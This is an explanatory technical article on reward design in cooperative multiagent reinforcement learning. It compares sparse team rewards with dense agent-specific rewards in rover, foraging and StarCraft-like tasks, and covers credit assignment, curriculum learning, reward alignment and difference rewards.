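# Sparse team rewards and dense individual rewards in cooperative multiagent learning: reward shaping and split optimisation

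## The training problem and the terms it uses

Cooperative multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent can be anything that senses and acts, such as a robot, a simulated footballer or a controller in an air traffic system. It tries actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Deciding what to reward is awkward in team tasks because the outcome the designer cares about, such as searching a whole area or winning a match, belongs to the team and often occurs only once, at the end. Rewarding individual agents more often makes learning easier, but they can collect plenty of these rewards while the team fails.

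### The rover task

Much of this literature uses the rover domain as a test bed. In this simulation, a team of robots explores a flat area and tries to observe points of interest. Some versions credit a point only when several rovers are there together, and the team gets its score only when the run is over. Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer (2014), in *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration*, give the reasons for sending a team. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover by joystick, and if one cheap rover breaks, the others can carry on. A team can also be in several places at once.

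Agogino and Tumer (2004), in *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-rover Systems*, set up the original version. Ten or thirty rovers start near the middle of a bounded plane and move for 15 time steps. Each has eight sensors, two for each quadrant around it. One of the pair sums up the points of interest in that quadrant, with more weight on valuable and nearby points, and the other does much the same for fellow rovers. A small neural network turns the eight readings into a movement. The score for the whole team is

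$$G = \sum_t \sum_k \frac{V_k}{\min_i \delta(L_k, L_{i,t})}$$

where $V_k$ is the value of point $k$, $L_k$ its location, $L_{i,t}$ the position of rover $i$ at step $t$, and $\delta$ the squared distance between the two, with a floor so that a rover sitting on top of a point does not earn an infinite score. The minimum in the denominator means that only the closest rover counts. A second rover at a point that a teammate already observes well adds nothing, so the best plan is to spread out.

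That version does not require rovers to act together. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Sample-Efficient Multiagent Coordination* (Khadka, Majumdar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the MERL method, used a harder version in which a point counts only if enough rovers reach it at the same time. The number needed is the coupling requirement, and the paper tested values from 1 to 7. With a requirement of three, two rovers at a point earn the same reward as none. The rovers have to infer the number from their rewards. The team's reward is the percentage of points observed by the end.

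Researchers still build on the domain. *Entropy-Augmented Multi-Objective Policy Optimization in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, Aydeniz and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the rovers cannot communicate with one another and the time they spend at a point also matters.

### Policies, episodes and returns

An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. At each time step $t$, rover $i$ receives an observation $o_i^t$ from its own sensors, which usually covers much less than the full state of the world, $s_t$. In Khadka and colleagues' version, a rover measures the signal strength from points and from other rovers in each 10-degree slice around it, much like a laser scanner, and near objects hide those behind them. The agent's policy, $\pi_i$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action $a_i^t$. In these studies the policy is a neural network, so training a rover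 means changing the network's weights.

The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_i^t$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, is the discount factor. A reward ten steps away keeps about 74% of its value at $\gamma = 0.97$, but only about 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.5$. Khadka and colleagues used both settings on the rover task, 0.5 for MERL and 0.97 for the methods they compared it with. Discounting is optional when episodes have a fixed end. Agogino and Tumer (2004) point out in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* that it is necessary when they don't, because the sum could otherwise grow without limit.

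### Two rewards in one game

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. It has $N$ agents, a set of states, and a set of observations and a set of actions for each agent. All agents act at once. The game is called "Markov" because the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and the agents' joint action.

For the problem of team training the game needs two kinds of reward, and Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, write both into the model. Each agent $i$ gets an agent-specific reward $r_i$ at every step, which depends on the state and on its own action. The whole team gets a team reward $G$ once, at the end of the episode. If the final state $s_T$ includes a record of the points observed so far, a designer who cares only about the task wants a joint policy $\pi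 = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ that makes

$$J_G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(s_T)]$$

as large as possible, where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over episodes that the team plays with $\pi$. An agent that learns from its own reward pursues a different quantity, $J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_i]$. Nothing in the definition of the game guarantees that a policy with a high $J_i$ for every agent also has a high $J_G$.

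Aydeniz and colleagues define the objective as the discounted agent-specific rewards, averaged over the agents, plus the discounted team reward. This choice matters because it treats the agents' own rewards as worth having for their own sake. A designer who only wants the points observed would leave the agents' own rewards out of the objective.

### Sparse, dense and proxy rewards

A sparse reward is zero or absent at almost every step. The team reward in the coupled rover task is sparse because it arrives only once per episode and is nearly always zero when the coupling requirement is high. For example, if an untrained rover has a one in ten chance of being at a given point at a given moment, independently of its teammates, then three particular rovers will all be there together one time in a thousand, and seven will be there together one time in ten million. Aydeniz and colleagues also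 note that "partial coordination yields no feedback."

A dense reward gives an agent information at nearly every step. For example, Khadka and colleagues gave each rover an agent-specific reward equal to the negative of its distance to the closest point of interest, so the reward rises whenever the rover moves towards that point and falls whenever it moves away.

In the hard cases, the team reward is sparse and the agent-specific reward is dense, but this is not always so. The 2004 team score changes slightly whenever the closest rover to some point moves (outside the floor on distance), so it is far more graded than a percentage of points observed. An agent's own reward can also be sparse. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) uses a task in which a rover earns a small local reward inside the observation radius of a point that the team has not yet harvested.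 Outside the radius of every point it earns nothing, so the local reward teaches it no more there than the team reward does.

A proxy reward is used during training in place of the objective the designer cares about. Rewarding each rover for being close to a point, for example, is a proxy for observing all the points. In practice, proxies tend to have more terms. In *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026), robots with different skills look for scattered targets, and the designers added an "attraction reward" that rises towards the centre of each target to help the robots find it. The full reward also has terms for reaching a target, going to the wrong one, each step, and the time taken to solve a target, plus a bonus. Each of these six terms has a constant weight that somebody has to set.

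### Two ways to improve a policy

An optimiser uses the reward to improve the network's weights. The methods discussed here use two kinds of optimiser, which need quite different feedback.

A policy gradient method estimates how the expected return would change if each weight of the policy went up or down slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises it. The common design pairs two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic, written $Q(o, a)$, estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ after observing $o$. The actor plays episodes with some random noise in its actions, so that it tries things it would not otherwise try. Each step goes into a store called the replay buffer as a record of the observation $o$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next observation $o'$. The learner then draws a random batch of records,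 old ones included, which lets a single experience serve many updates. For each record it computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(o', a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the actor would take next. The target is the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate of what comes afterwards. The learner nudges the critic towards these targets and nudges the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. TD3, the policy gradient algorithm inside MERL, keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic.

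The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the agents will lack once deployed, such as the observations and actions of all their teammates. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

A policy gradient therefore needs a reward that differs between better and worse actions and appears often enough in the buffer. If every record holds a reward of zero, the targets settle at zero, the critic rates all actions equally, and the actor has no gradient to follow. A reward at the end of an episode can still help, because the targets carry it back to earlier steps, one step per update, but the team has to earn it at least a few times first.

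An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of policies and computes no gradient. Each policy plays one or more whole episodes, and its score is its fitness. Selection favours the fitter policies as the basis for the next generation. The algorithm keeps the best few, called elites, unchanged so that good policies are not lost. It creates other policies through mutation, which randomly changes a policy's weights, and crossover, which combines parts of two existing policies.

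Simpler versions also work. In Agogino and Tumer's experiments, each rover kept its own population of ten networks and used no crossover. Before each trial, the rover chose its best network nine times in ten and a random one otherwise, then added a random number to every weight. It used the resulting network for the whole trial, added it to the population with its score, and deleted the worst member.

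An evolutionary algorithm needs only one number per episode. The number does not have to indicate which step or which rover earned it, so $G$ can serve as the fitness unchanged. However, the algorithm gets very little information from each episode. From a 15-step trial with ten rovers, a gradient learner with dense rewards stores 150 rewarded steps, while an algorithm that evolves whole teams gets one score. Evolution also needs some policies in the population to score better than others. Santos and colleagues give the example of a team that mostly sits idle near one point and a team that mostly wanders near other points. Both may receive the same reward, in which case selection cannot favour the wandering team, even though it may be closer to a better strategy.

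### The dilemma and the choices that follow from it

The team reward is the right objective because a high $G$ is by definition what the designer wants. But it is seldom informative, partly because agents rarely receive it. *MIR* (2025) reports that on sparse-reward team tasks, agents trained with MAPPO, a standard policy gradient method for teams, did not find the rewards effectively when the maps were larger or the tasks harder.

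The other reason is that all the agents share the rewards, and it applies even when rewards are frequent. Yliniemi and colleagues imagine a team of 100 in which each agent accounts for about 1% of the score. If one agent does nothing while the others happen to do well, the score rises and the idle agent learns to keep doing nothing. Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent earned a shared reward, and temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which step earned it. A rover team with a single score at the end of the episode faces both.

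Unlike the team reward, the agent-specific reward gives a rover immediate feedback on whether it has moved closer to a point, whatever its teammates are doing. But it may be the wrong objective. Yliniemi and colleagues mention that a team of rovers, each rewarded for photographing interesting rocks, can score very well with hundreds of pictures of the same rock. In the coupled rover task, a rover rewarded for closeness learns to drive to a point but not to arrive there with teammates. A rover that always heads for the nearest point may also neglect one that no teammate can reach.

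How sharp the dilemma is depends on the task. With a coupling requirement of one, a single rover that stumbles on a point already moves the team's score, and training on $G$ may be good enough. The designer's choices therefore come in roughly this order:

1. Train on $G$ alone and find out whether it is informative often enough. If it is, there is no proxy that could go wrong.
2. If it is not, write an agent-specific reward, and check whether agents that raise it also tend to raise $G$.
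3. Add the two together into a mixed reward, which means finding weights for them.
4. Restrict the extra reward to forms with a guarantee, for instance that the policies which were best under the original reward remain the best.
5. Keep the two rewards apart and give each its own optimiser. MERL does this, with a policy gradient for $r_i$ and evolution for $G$, though somebody still has to write $r_i$.
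6. Hand the choice of rewards or weights to an outer search that judges each candidate by the $G$ it leads to.

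## Training on the team reward alone

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent only the team reward $G$, which avoids the errors a proxy reward can introduce. Designers who add other rewards usually still evaluate the results by $G$. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), for example, trains agents on the sparse team reward plus a shaping term to speed up learning on a limited training budget, but compares candidate shaping terms by the sparse reward alone. Training on $G$ alone is therefore useful even if it fails, because it provides a baseline for later methods.

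### The chance of a first success

Whether the run can work depends first on how often an untrained team earns anything. Suppose there are four points of interest and exactly $n$ rovers, and a point counts only if all $n$ are there at the end of the episode. Suppose also that each untrained rover ends at any given point with probability 0.05, independently of the others. The chance that all of them end at one particular point is $0.05^n$. They can't all be at two points at once, so the chances for the four points add up:

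$$P(\text{any reward}) = 4 \times 0.05^n$$

| Rovers needed ($n$) | Chance of reward per episode | Average episodes to the first reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |
| 5 | about 1 in a million | 800,000 |
| 7 | about 3 in a billion | 320 million |

With one rover the team reward is hardly sparse, and with three a simulator can still run enough steps for the team to score. With seven rovers and 50 steps per episode, the length Aydeniz and colleagues used for their rovers, the team would need about 16 billion steps on average to score once. By comparison, in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) trained 11 algorithms on a range of team tasks for at most 100 million steps each.

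The calculation is rough. Real rovers start close together and may share one network, so they tend to move alike, which makes an accidental meeting more likely. Having more rovers than the coupling requirement also helps. Aydeniz and colleagues tested ten rovers with two points and five rovers with one point, both with a coupling requirement of five. At a probability of 0.05 per rover and point, the chance of a reward is about 1.3 in 10,000 in the first set-up and 3 in 10 million in the second, roughly 400 times lower. Agents that were also rewarded for their own novel observations did moderately well in the first set-up but never observed the point in the second.

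### What happens when every score is zero

A policy gradient method has nothing to follow when all rewards are zero. In methods such as MAPPO, the update for agent $i$ is roughly

$$\Delta\theta_i \propto \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i^t \mid o_i^t)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the agent's network and $A_t$, the advantage, is the return that followed step $t$ minus the return that the critic predicted. Once the critic has learned to predict zero, every advantage is zero, and so is the sum. Many implementations add a small bonus for acting randomly, and in that case the bonus is all that the agents have left to learn from.

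Evolution also has no differences in reward to select on until a team succeeds, so the tie-break picks the elites. Mutation keeps changing the population, but the search is random, and there is no reason to expect the hundredth generation to be closer to a success than the first. With ten teams that each play one episode per generation and a success chance of 0.0005 per episode, the first success takes about 200 generations on average.

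Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, show the gradient stall on five maps of a simulator modelled on the video game StarCraft II. Their team received 1 for winning a battle and 0 otherwise. IPPO, a policy gradient method in which the critic sees only one agent's own observations, won nothing on any map. MAPPO, whose critic sees the whole team's situation, won nothing on four maps and reached an average win rate of 36% on the fifth, with a standard deviation of 49 points over five runs. A spread that wide is possible only if some runs won nearly every battle and others nearly none. (TD3 and MADDPG, two other gradient methods, also failed on the team reward in Khadka and colleagues' rover experiments.)

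Nimonkar and colleagues tried three standard exploration methods on one of the maps where MAPPO had failed: adding noise to its actions, adding noise to its network weights, and changing the bonus for random actions. They tuned the strength of each, but MAPPO still never won. Earlier work had found both IPPO and MAPPO effective on StarCraft maps, but the usual reward there also includes points for damaging individual enemies, so those teams got feedback long before their first victory.

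In the same experiments, MAPPO did learn from the win-only reward in a version of the game with random starting positions and unit types. With five agents, it ended up with a better average policy than Nimonkar and colleagues' proposed method. They suspect that the game's randomness led the agents to try more things. Training on $G$ can therefore work even when the reward is only 0 or 1, so it's worth measuring how often the team earns it.

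Before training, a designer can let the untrained team play a few thousand episodes and count those with a non-zero score. If there are none in 3,000 episodes, the chance per episode is probably below one in a thousand. During training, the warning sign is a score that stays at zero while the agents behave much as they did at the start. Nimonkar and colleagues describe IPPO's agents as still acting essentially at random. The critic's error is a poor guide because, when every score is zero, a critic that always predicts zero is always right, and its error curve can look like that of a finished run. Repeating the run with several random seeds also helps, since a single one of the runs behind MAPPO's 36% would have made the task look either solved or hopeless.

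If the team sometimes scores but doesn't improve, the problem is different, and more of the standard methods can help.

### Assigning credit for a reward

After a first success, the learner still faces both credit assignment problems, over time steps and over agents. Suppose two rovers out of five are waiting at a point that needs three. At step 30 a third rover turns towards them, and the episode ends at step 50 with a score of 1. All five rovers receive that same reward at the end, even though the turn at step 30 mattered a lot, most other steps mattered little, and the two rovers that stayed elsewhere contributed nothing.

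MAPPO handles the time steps with its central critic. The critic learns to predict the team's return, $V(s_t)$, from information about the whole team . The basic ingredient of the advantage is the change in that prediction from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic has learned from enough successes that three rovers near a point usually earn a reward, its prediction might jump from 0.1 to 0.6 when the third rover turns toward the point. With no discounting, that step gets a credit of 0.5 immediately, although the reward arrives 20 steps later. MAPPO then limits how far one update can change the probability of an action, which keeps training stable. It does less to separate the contributions of individual rovers. The critic takes all the rovers' positions into account, so the credit is less noisy than the raw score, but in the basic version every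 rover gets the same 0.5, including the two that were nowhere near the point.

QMIX, the best-known method of value factorisation, deals with the agents more directly. It has no separate actors. Each agent has a network that scores its possible actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In training, a mixing network combines the agents' scores $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$ into a single estimate for the team:

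$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_N;\, s), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

The learner fits $Q_{\text{tot}}$ to the same kind of target as an ordinary critic, using the team reward, which handles credit assignment across time steps. The error in $Q_{\text{tot}}$ also passes back through the mixing network and changes each agent's network according to how strongly that agent's score affected the total. The condition on the right means raising one agent's score cannot lower the team's estimate, so each agent can pick its own best action and the combination will also be best for the team according to $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

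That condition is awkward in tightly coupled tasks. It means an agent's ranking of its own actions can't depend on what its teammates choose at the same moment, but driving to a point is only worthwhile if the others come too. QPLEX, a later method, combines the scores more flexibly.

Return redistribution leaves the learner alone and changes the rewards it receives. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), in *TAR²*, split the score of an episode $\tau$ over steps and agents:

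$$r_i^t = w_{i,t}^{\text{agent}} \, w_t^{\text{time}} \, G(\tau)$$

The time weights add up to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights add up to 1 at each step, so the small rewards add up to the original score. If step 30 gets a time weight of 0.2 and the rover that turned gets half of that step, it receives a tenth of the original score at that step. The weights come from a neural network that takes whole episodes as input, including how they ended, and learns to predict rewards that sum to the true score. To divide a step among the agents, it estimates how much each one adds to different subsets of the team. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also splits the return first over time and then over agents, while several older methods handle only one of the two. Kapoor and colleagues report faster learning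 than two earlier redistribution methods on simulated football and a lightweight version of StarCraft.

All of these methods need some episodes with a nonzero score. If $G$ is zero in every episode, MAPPO's critic and QMIX's mixing network both learn to predict zero, and every share that TAR² assigns is zero. The methods can make good use of a handful of early successes, which may well be enough with three rovers. With seven, they would need the same 320 million episodes as any other method to reach a first success.

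### Sparse and dense rewards on the same tasks

Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026), in *LLM-ALSO*, directly compare sparse and dense rewards in level-based foraging, a grid world in which agents collect food. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their combined levels are high enough, so some items need several agents at once. In the sparse version, the agents trained on the task reward alone. In the dense version, they also got a fixed shaping reward, with terms for behaviour such as approaching food, covering the map and being in position to collect together. Wu and colleagues tested both versions on the original sparse reward, where 1.00 is a perfect score. The table gives the average test score over the whole of training, which reflects both how fast the team learned and how well it performed by the end.

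| Task | QMIX, sparse | QMIX, dense | MAPPO, sparse | MAPPO, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 food | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 8×8, 2 agents, 2 food, short sight | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 10×10, 2 agents, 1 food | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 15×15, 3 agents, 4 food | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

On the 8×8 maps, the dense reward made almost no difference. MAPPO and QMIX both reached a peak score of 1.00 with or without it, because two agents on a small grid run into food often enough to learn from the team reward alone. On the largest map, the dense reward raised MAPPO's average from 0.42 to 0.55 and its peak from 0.75 to 0.84, although the peaks varied by 0.10 or more between runs. QMIX's peak stayed at about 0.05 on that map with or without the dense reward. QMIX trained for only about 2 million steps there,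 compared with 10 million for MAPPO, so these results are weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

Adding a dense reward does not always improve performance. On the 10×10 map, QMIX's peak fell from 0.85 to 0.76 with the shaping reward, though the dense runs were also more erratic. Wu and colleagues had picked the dense reward from three ready-made versions, so better terms or weights might have helped. Training on $G$ avoids the work of finding them.

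Papadopoulos and colleagues did no dense-reward runs for comparison, but they tested harder sparse-reward tasks. On an 11×11 foraging map with three agents and two items of food, ten of the eleven algorithms scored 0.00 after 10 million steps, and QMIX scored 0.08. Some algorithms did better on a larger 30×30 grid with seven agents and four items, where MAPPO scored 0.57 and MAA2C, a simpler relative, scored 0.71. More agents and more food probably create more chances to collect food by luck, as spare rovers do, and the agents on the larger grid could also see further.

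The same benchmark includes Overcooked, in which two cooks earn a reward when they deliver soup. MAPPO and MAA2C scored 280 and 287 in a layout with one small room. In a layout where the cooks have to carry things around a ring, no algorithm averaged more than 0.13, even after 100 million steps. Whether a reward is too sparse therefore depends on the layout as much as on the reward rule.

Researchers disagree about whether value factorisation can learn from sparse rewards at all. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that its assumptions hold when rewards are very sparse, and according to an earlier benchmark it needs fairly dense ones. Papadopoulos and colleagues dispute this, citing QPLEX, which scored 0.60 on a 9×9 foraging map and 11.7 in a warehouse with four robots. However, the margins on those scores are 0.49 and 10.8, and QMIX scored zero in the same warehouse. Factorisation evidently can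 learn from sparse rewards, but on these numbers it is unreliable.

### Keeping the reward and changing the task

If first successes are too rare, a designer can use curriculum learning, which makes the task easier for a while instead of making the reward denser. In the earlier calculation, this would raise each rover's 0.05 chance of ending at the point. If seven rovers start so close to a single point that each ends there half the time, all seven will be there together about once in 128 episodes, compared with once in 1.28 billion at 0.05 each.

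Lin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CCL*, automate this for teams under the name collaborative curriculum learning. A task in their method consists of a start and a goal for each agent, and the team earns 1 only when every agent is at its goal. MAPPO trains the agents, and an evolutionary algorithm runs alongside it. What evolves is the population of tasks, while the policies learn by gradient. The procedure goes as follows:

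1. Create a first population of tasks in which the goals are very close to the agents, typically within about 1% of the size of the task space.
2. Train the team on a sample of these tasks and record its success rate $r$ on each.
3. Give each sampled task a fitness based on $r$. The aim is to favour tasks that the team solves about half the time, since it learns little from tasks it always or never solves.
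4. Estimate the fitness of the remaining tasks from the most similar ones in the sample, which saves playing them all.
5. Create new tasks by crossover and mutation. In crossover, each agent's part of the task has an even chance of changing or staying as it is, so the task can get harder for one agent while it stays the same for another.
6. Train on a mixture of new and old tasks, so that the team doesn't forget what it could already do, and repeat from step 2.

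Anyone who implements this should check the third step. The printed formula is

$$f = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|r - 0.5|}}$$

which equals 0.5 when the team succeeds half the time and rises to 0.73 when it always or never succeeds. Taken literally, it gives the lowest fitness to the tasks that the method is meant to favour. Without the minus sign in the exponent, the fitness would peak at $r = 0.5$ and fall to 0.27 at either end, which fits the description in the text, so this may just be a misprint.

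Lin and colleagues tested the evolving curriculum on five tasks with a reward of 0 or 1, using three random seeds. In three of the tasks, simple simulated particles had to cover landmarks or push balls to them. The other two came from a physics simulation of hide-and-seek in which agents use ramps and boxes. MAPPO without a curriculum succeeded less than 1% of the time on four tasks and 2% on the ball-pushing task. With the evolving curriculum, the success rates were between 95% and 99%.

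Any good curriculum seems to provide most of that gain. VACL, an earlier method that also generates intermediate tasks, reached 90% to 95% on the same five tasks. The new method leads it by four to nine points, measured on only three seeds. POET, another method that evolves tasks, did much worse, staying below 1% on both hide-and-seek tasks and reaching 10% on the harder landmark task.

The curriculum doesn't change the objective, since the agents are never rewarded for partial progress, but someone still has to tune the starting distance, the size of the mutations and the share of old tasks by hand. More importantly, the designer needs a task that has easier versions and a simulator that can start the team anywhere. Moving points of interest closer to the rovers is simple in simulation, but a team that has to learn in one fixed environment can't use this method.

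Nimonkar and colleagues train agents to learn from failed episodes, without a hand-made sequence of easier tasks or any reward for partial progress. The designer specifies one goal state for the whole team, such as zero total enemy health. An episode that ends with enemy health at 60 still serves as an example of how to reach 60. The critic learns which actions tend to lead to which later team states, and the agents choose the actions it rates most likely to reach the goal. On the five StarCraft-like maps where IPPO never won, this method reached win rates between 84% and 100%.

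The method requires a task that the designer can express as a state to reach. This is easy when the task is to observe all points, but harder when it is to maximise a score that trades off several aims. The method also has limits on hard control problems. When each agent controlled some of the joints of a simulated humanoid, the agents kept it at the target position for only about 3 of 1,000 steps, although IPPO didn't manage even one.

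## Writing an agent-specific reward and checking it against the team objective

If the team almost never earns its reward and the task has no easier version to start from, the designer can give each agent a reward of its own. Designers usually pick a skill that the task needs and reward progress in it. Khadka and colleagues suggest that in football these rewards could cover passing, dribbling and running, while the team reward is for winning.

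In their own experiments, the skill was mostly getting close to something. In a predator-prey task, slow predators chase a faster prey. The team reward counts how often they touch the prey, and each predator's own reward is based on its average distance to the prey. In a task called keep-away, agents try to reach a target while an opponent pushes them back. Each agent's reward depends on its distance to the target, and the team reward is the sum of these individual rewards. The two rewards are much less closely related in the rover task, where an agent's own reward measures its distance to the nearest point and the team reward counts observed points.

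Distance rewards are quick to write, and an agent can compute them from its own sensors, but they score each agent as if it were alone. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) warn in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards "often fail to encourage individual agents to sacrifice for the greater good."

### Two rovers and two points

Khadka and colleagues illustrate this with two rovers and two points of interest, P1 and P2. The team's objective is to observe both points, and one rover is enough to observe each. Rover 1 has enough fuel to reach either point and is closer to P2. Rover 2 can reach only P2. The rovers can't communicate. The best plan is for rover 1 to take the longer trip to P1 and leave P2 to rover 2. But if each rover's reward is the negative of its distance to the closest point, rover 1 also drives to P2, and nobody observes P1.

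A made-up example shows how strong the pull towards P2 is. P1 is at −6 on a line, rover 1 starts at 0, P2 is at 4 and rover 2 starts at 7. Rovers move one unit per step and the episode lasts six steps, so rover 1 can reach either point but not both. The table shows rover 1's undiscounted return and the percentage of points observed.

| Rover 1's plan | Rover 1's own return | $G$ if rover 2 goes to P2 | $G$ if rover 2 stays put |
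|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | −24 | 50% | 0% |
| Go to P1 | −15 | 100% | 50% |
| Go to P2 | −6 | 50% | 50% |

Rover 1 loses reward on its very first step towards P1, because its distance to the closest point rises from 4 to 5. Better exploration would not help, since P2 really is the best plan under this reward. (The gradient learner that Khadka and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two rewards settled on it too.)

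The reward is still partly useful. Both trips earn more reward than staying put, so a rover trained on it learns to find points and drive to them, and only its choice of point is wrong. A designer could fix this case by rewarding rover 1 for closeness to P1, but that requires working out the solution by hand first, and a new map would need a new fix.

### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, developed a theory of which private rewards are safe to give to the members of a large group. Let $z$ stand for everything that happened in an episode, $z_i$ for agent $i$'s part of it and $z_{-i}$ for the rest. Let $g_i$ be whatever agent $i$ tries to maximise, such as its return. The rewards are fully aligned, or factored, if

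$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

for every agent $i$ and every pair $z$, $z'$ that differ only in that agent's part. In other words, as long as the teammates' behaviour stays the same, a change that helps the agent also helps the team, and a change that hurts the agent also hurts the team.

This guarantee covers only changes that one agent makes alone. If a point needs three rovers and none are there, no single rover can raise $G$ by going there, and a fully aligned reward gives none of them a reason to go.

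The other property is learnability, which is about how easily an agent can see the effect of its own behaviour in its reward. Published definitions differ in detail. A simple version is

$$L_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i', z_{-i})\,\big|}{\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,g_i(z_i, z_{-i}) - g_i(z_i, z_{-i}')\,\big|}$$

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio. The numerator is the average change in agent $i$'s reward when only agent $i$ behaves differently. The denominator is the average change when agent $i$ does the same thing and all its teammates behave differently.

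Using the team reward $G$ as each agent's reward aligns it perfectly with the team objective, but its learnability is often very low. Suppose 100 agents each contribute an independent random amount of similar size to $G$. Changes by the other 99 agents typically shift $G$ about $\sqrt{99}$ times as much as a change by one agent, so the learnability is about 0.1. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that shared rewards usually have low learnability in large groups.

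Rover 1's distance reward has the opposite problem. Nothing rover 2 does can change it, so the denominator is zero and its learnability is infinite, but it is misaligned. Tumer and Wolpert point out that rewards cannot, in general, be both factored and infinitely learnable for every agent. The practical aim is a reward that does well on both measures.

### A test to run before training

Few hand-written rewards are fully aligned, so it's more useful to estimate how often they agree with $G$. A designer with a simulator can do this without training anything:

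1. Play some episodes and record what every agent did.
2. Pick an episode and an agent $i$. Replace that agent's actions with different ones, keep its teammates' actions as they were, and replay the episode.
3. Compute the change in agent $i$'s return, $\Delta R_i$, and the change in the team reward, $\Delta G$.
4. Repeat many times. Count the cases where both changes have the same sign, the cases where they have opposite signs, and the cases where at least one of them is zero.

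The estimated alignment is

$$A_i = \frac{n_{\text{same}}}{n_{\text{same}} + n_{\text{opposite}}}$$

and the designer should report the number of ties next to it.

The two-rover table is small enough to calculate the alignment by hand. Rover 1 has three plans, which make three pairs, and comparing each pair under both of rover 2's behaviours gives six comparisons. The rewards move in the same direction in three of them and in opposite directions in one, and $G$ doesn't change in the other two. The alignment is therefore 75%, or three of the four comparisons in which $G$ changes. But the one failure is the choice between P1 and P2 when rover 2 goes to P2, and this choice decides whether the team succeeds. If the sample includes only episodes in which rover 2 goes to P2, the estimate drops to 50%.

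So it matters a lot where the episodes come from. Episodes from untrained agents mostly test whether the reward teaches basic skills, and they will probably make a distance reward look better than it is. It's better to add episodes from agents that already have those skills, such as scripted teammates or agents trained briefly on the proposed reward. The individual disagreements are worth checking too, not just the percentage.

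The other difficulty is that almost every comparison in a tightly coupled task will be a tie, because $G$ is zero before and after the change. The designer can get around this by setting up situations close to a success. For example, suppose two rovers are at a distant point that needs three, and a third rover can either join them or drive to a nearer, empty point. Driving to the nearer point earns the third rover a higher distance reward but earns the team nothing.

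Only untied comparisons make the estimate more precise. If the true alignment is 80%, 400 independent untied comparisons give a standard error of 2 percentage points, and 20 give about 9.

There is some evidence that this kind of check saves time. *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) presents a way to visualise how good a reward is, and tests it on rovers whose movements did not always go as intended. In the harder of the two tasks, where the environment also changed over time, selecting good rewards this way was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations. Agogino and Tumer also used the method to design new rewards suited to what the rovers could observe.

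### Difference rewards

A designer can also start from $G$ and derive a reward that is aligned by construction. Tumer and Wolpert consider rewards of the form

$$g_i(z) = \beta\,[\,G(z) - B(z_{-i})\,]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number and $B$ is any function that ignores agent $i$'s part. These are always factored, and the proof takes one line. If $z$ and $z'$ differ only in agent $i$'s part, then $B$ is the same for both and cancels:

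$$g_i(z) - g_i(z') = \beta\,[\,G(z) - G(z')\,]$$

The agent's reward and the team's therefore always move in the same direction. This leaves the designer free to choose $B$ so that it removes as much of the teammates' noise as possible. The difference reward does this by taking $B$ to be the score that the team would have had without the agent:

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i} \cup c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is a fixed replacement for the agent's behaviour, most often doing nothing or being absent. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life" utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never been born.

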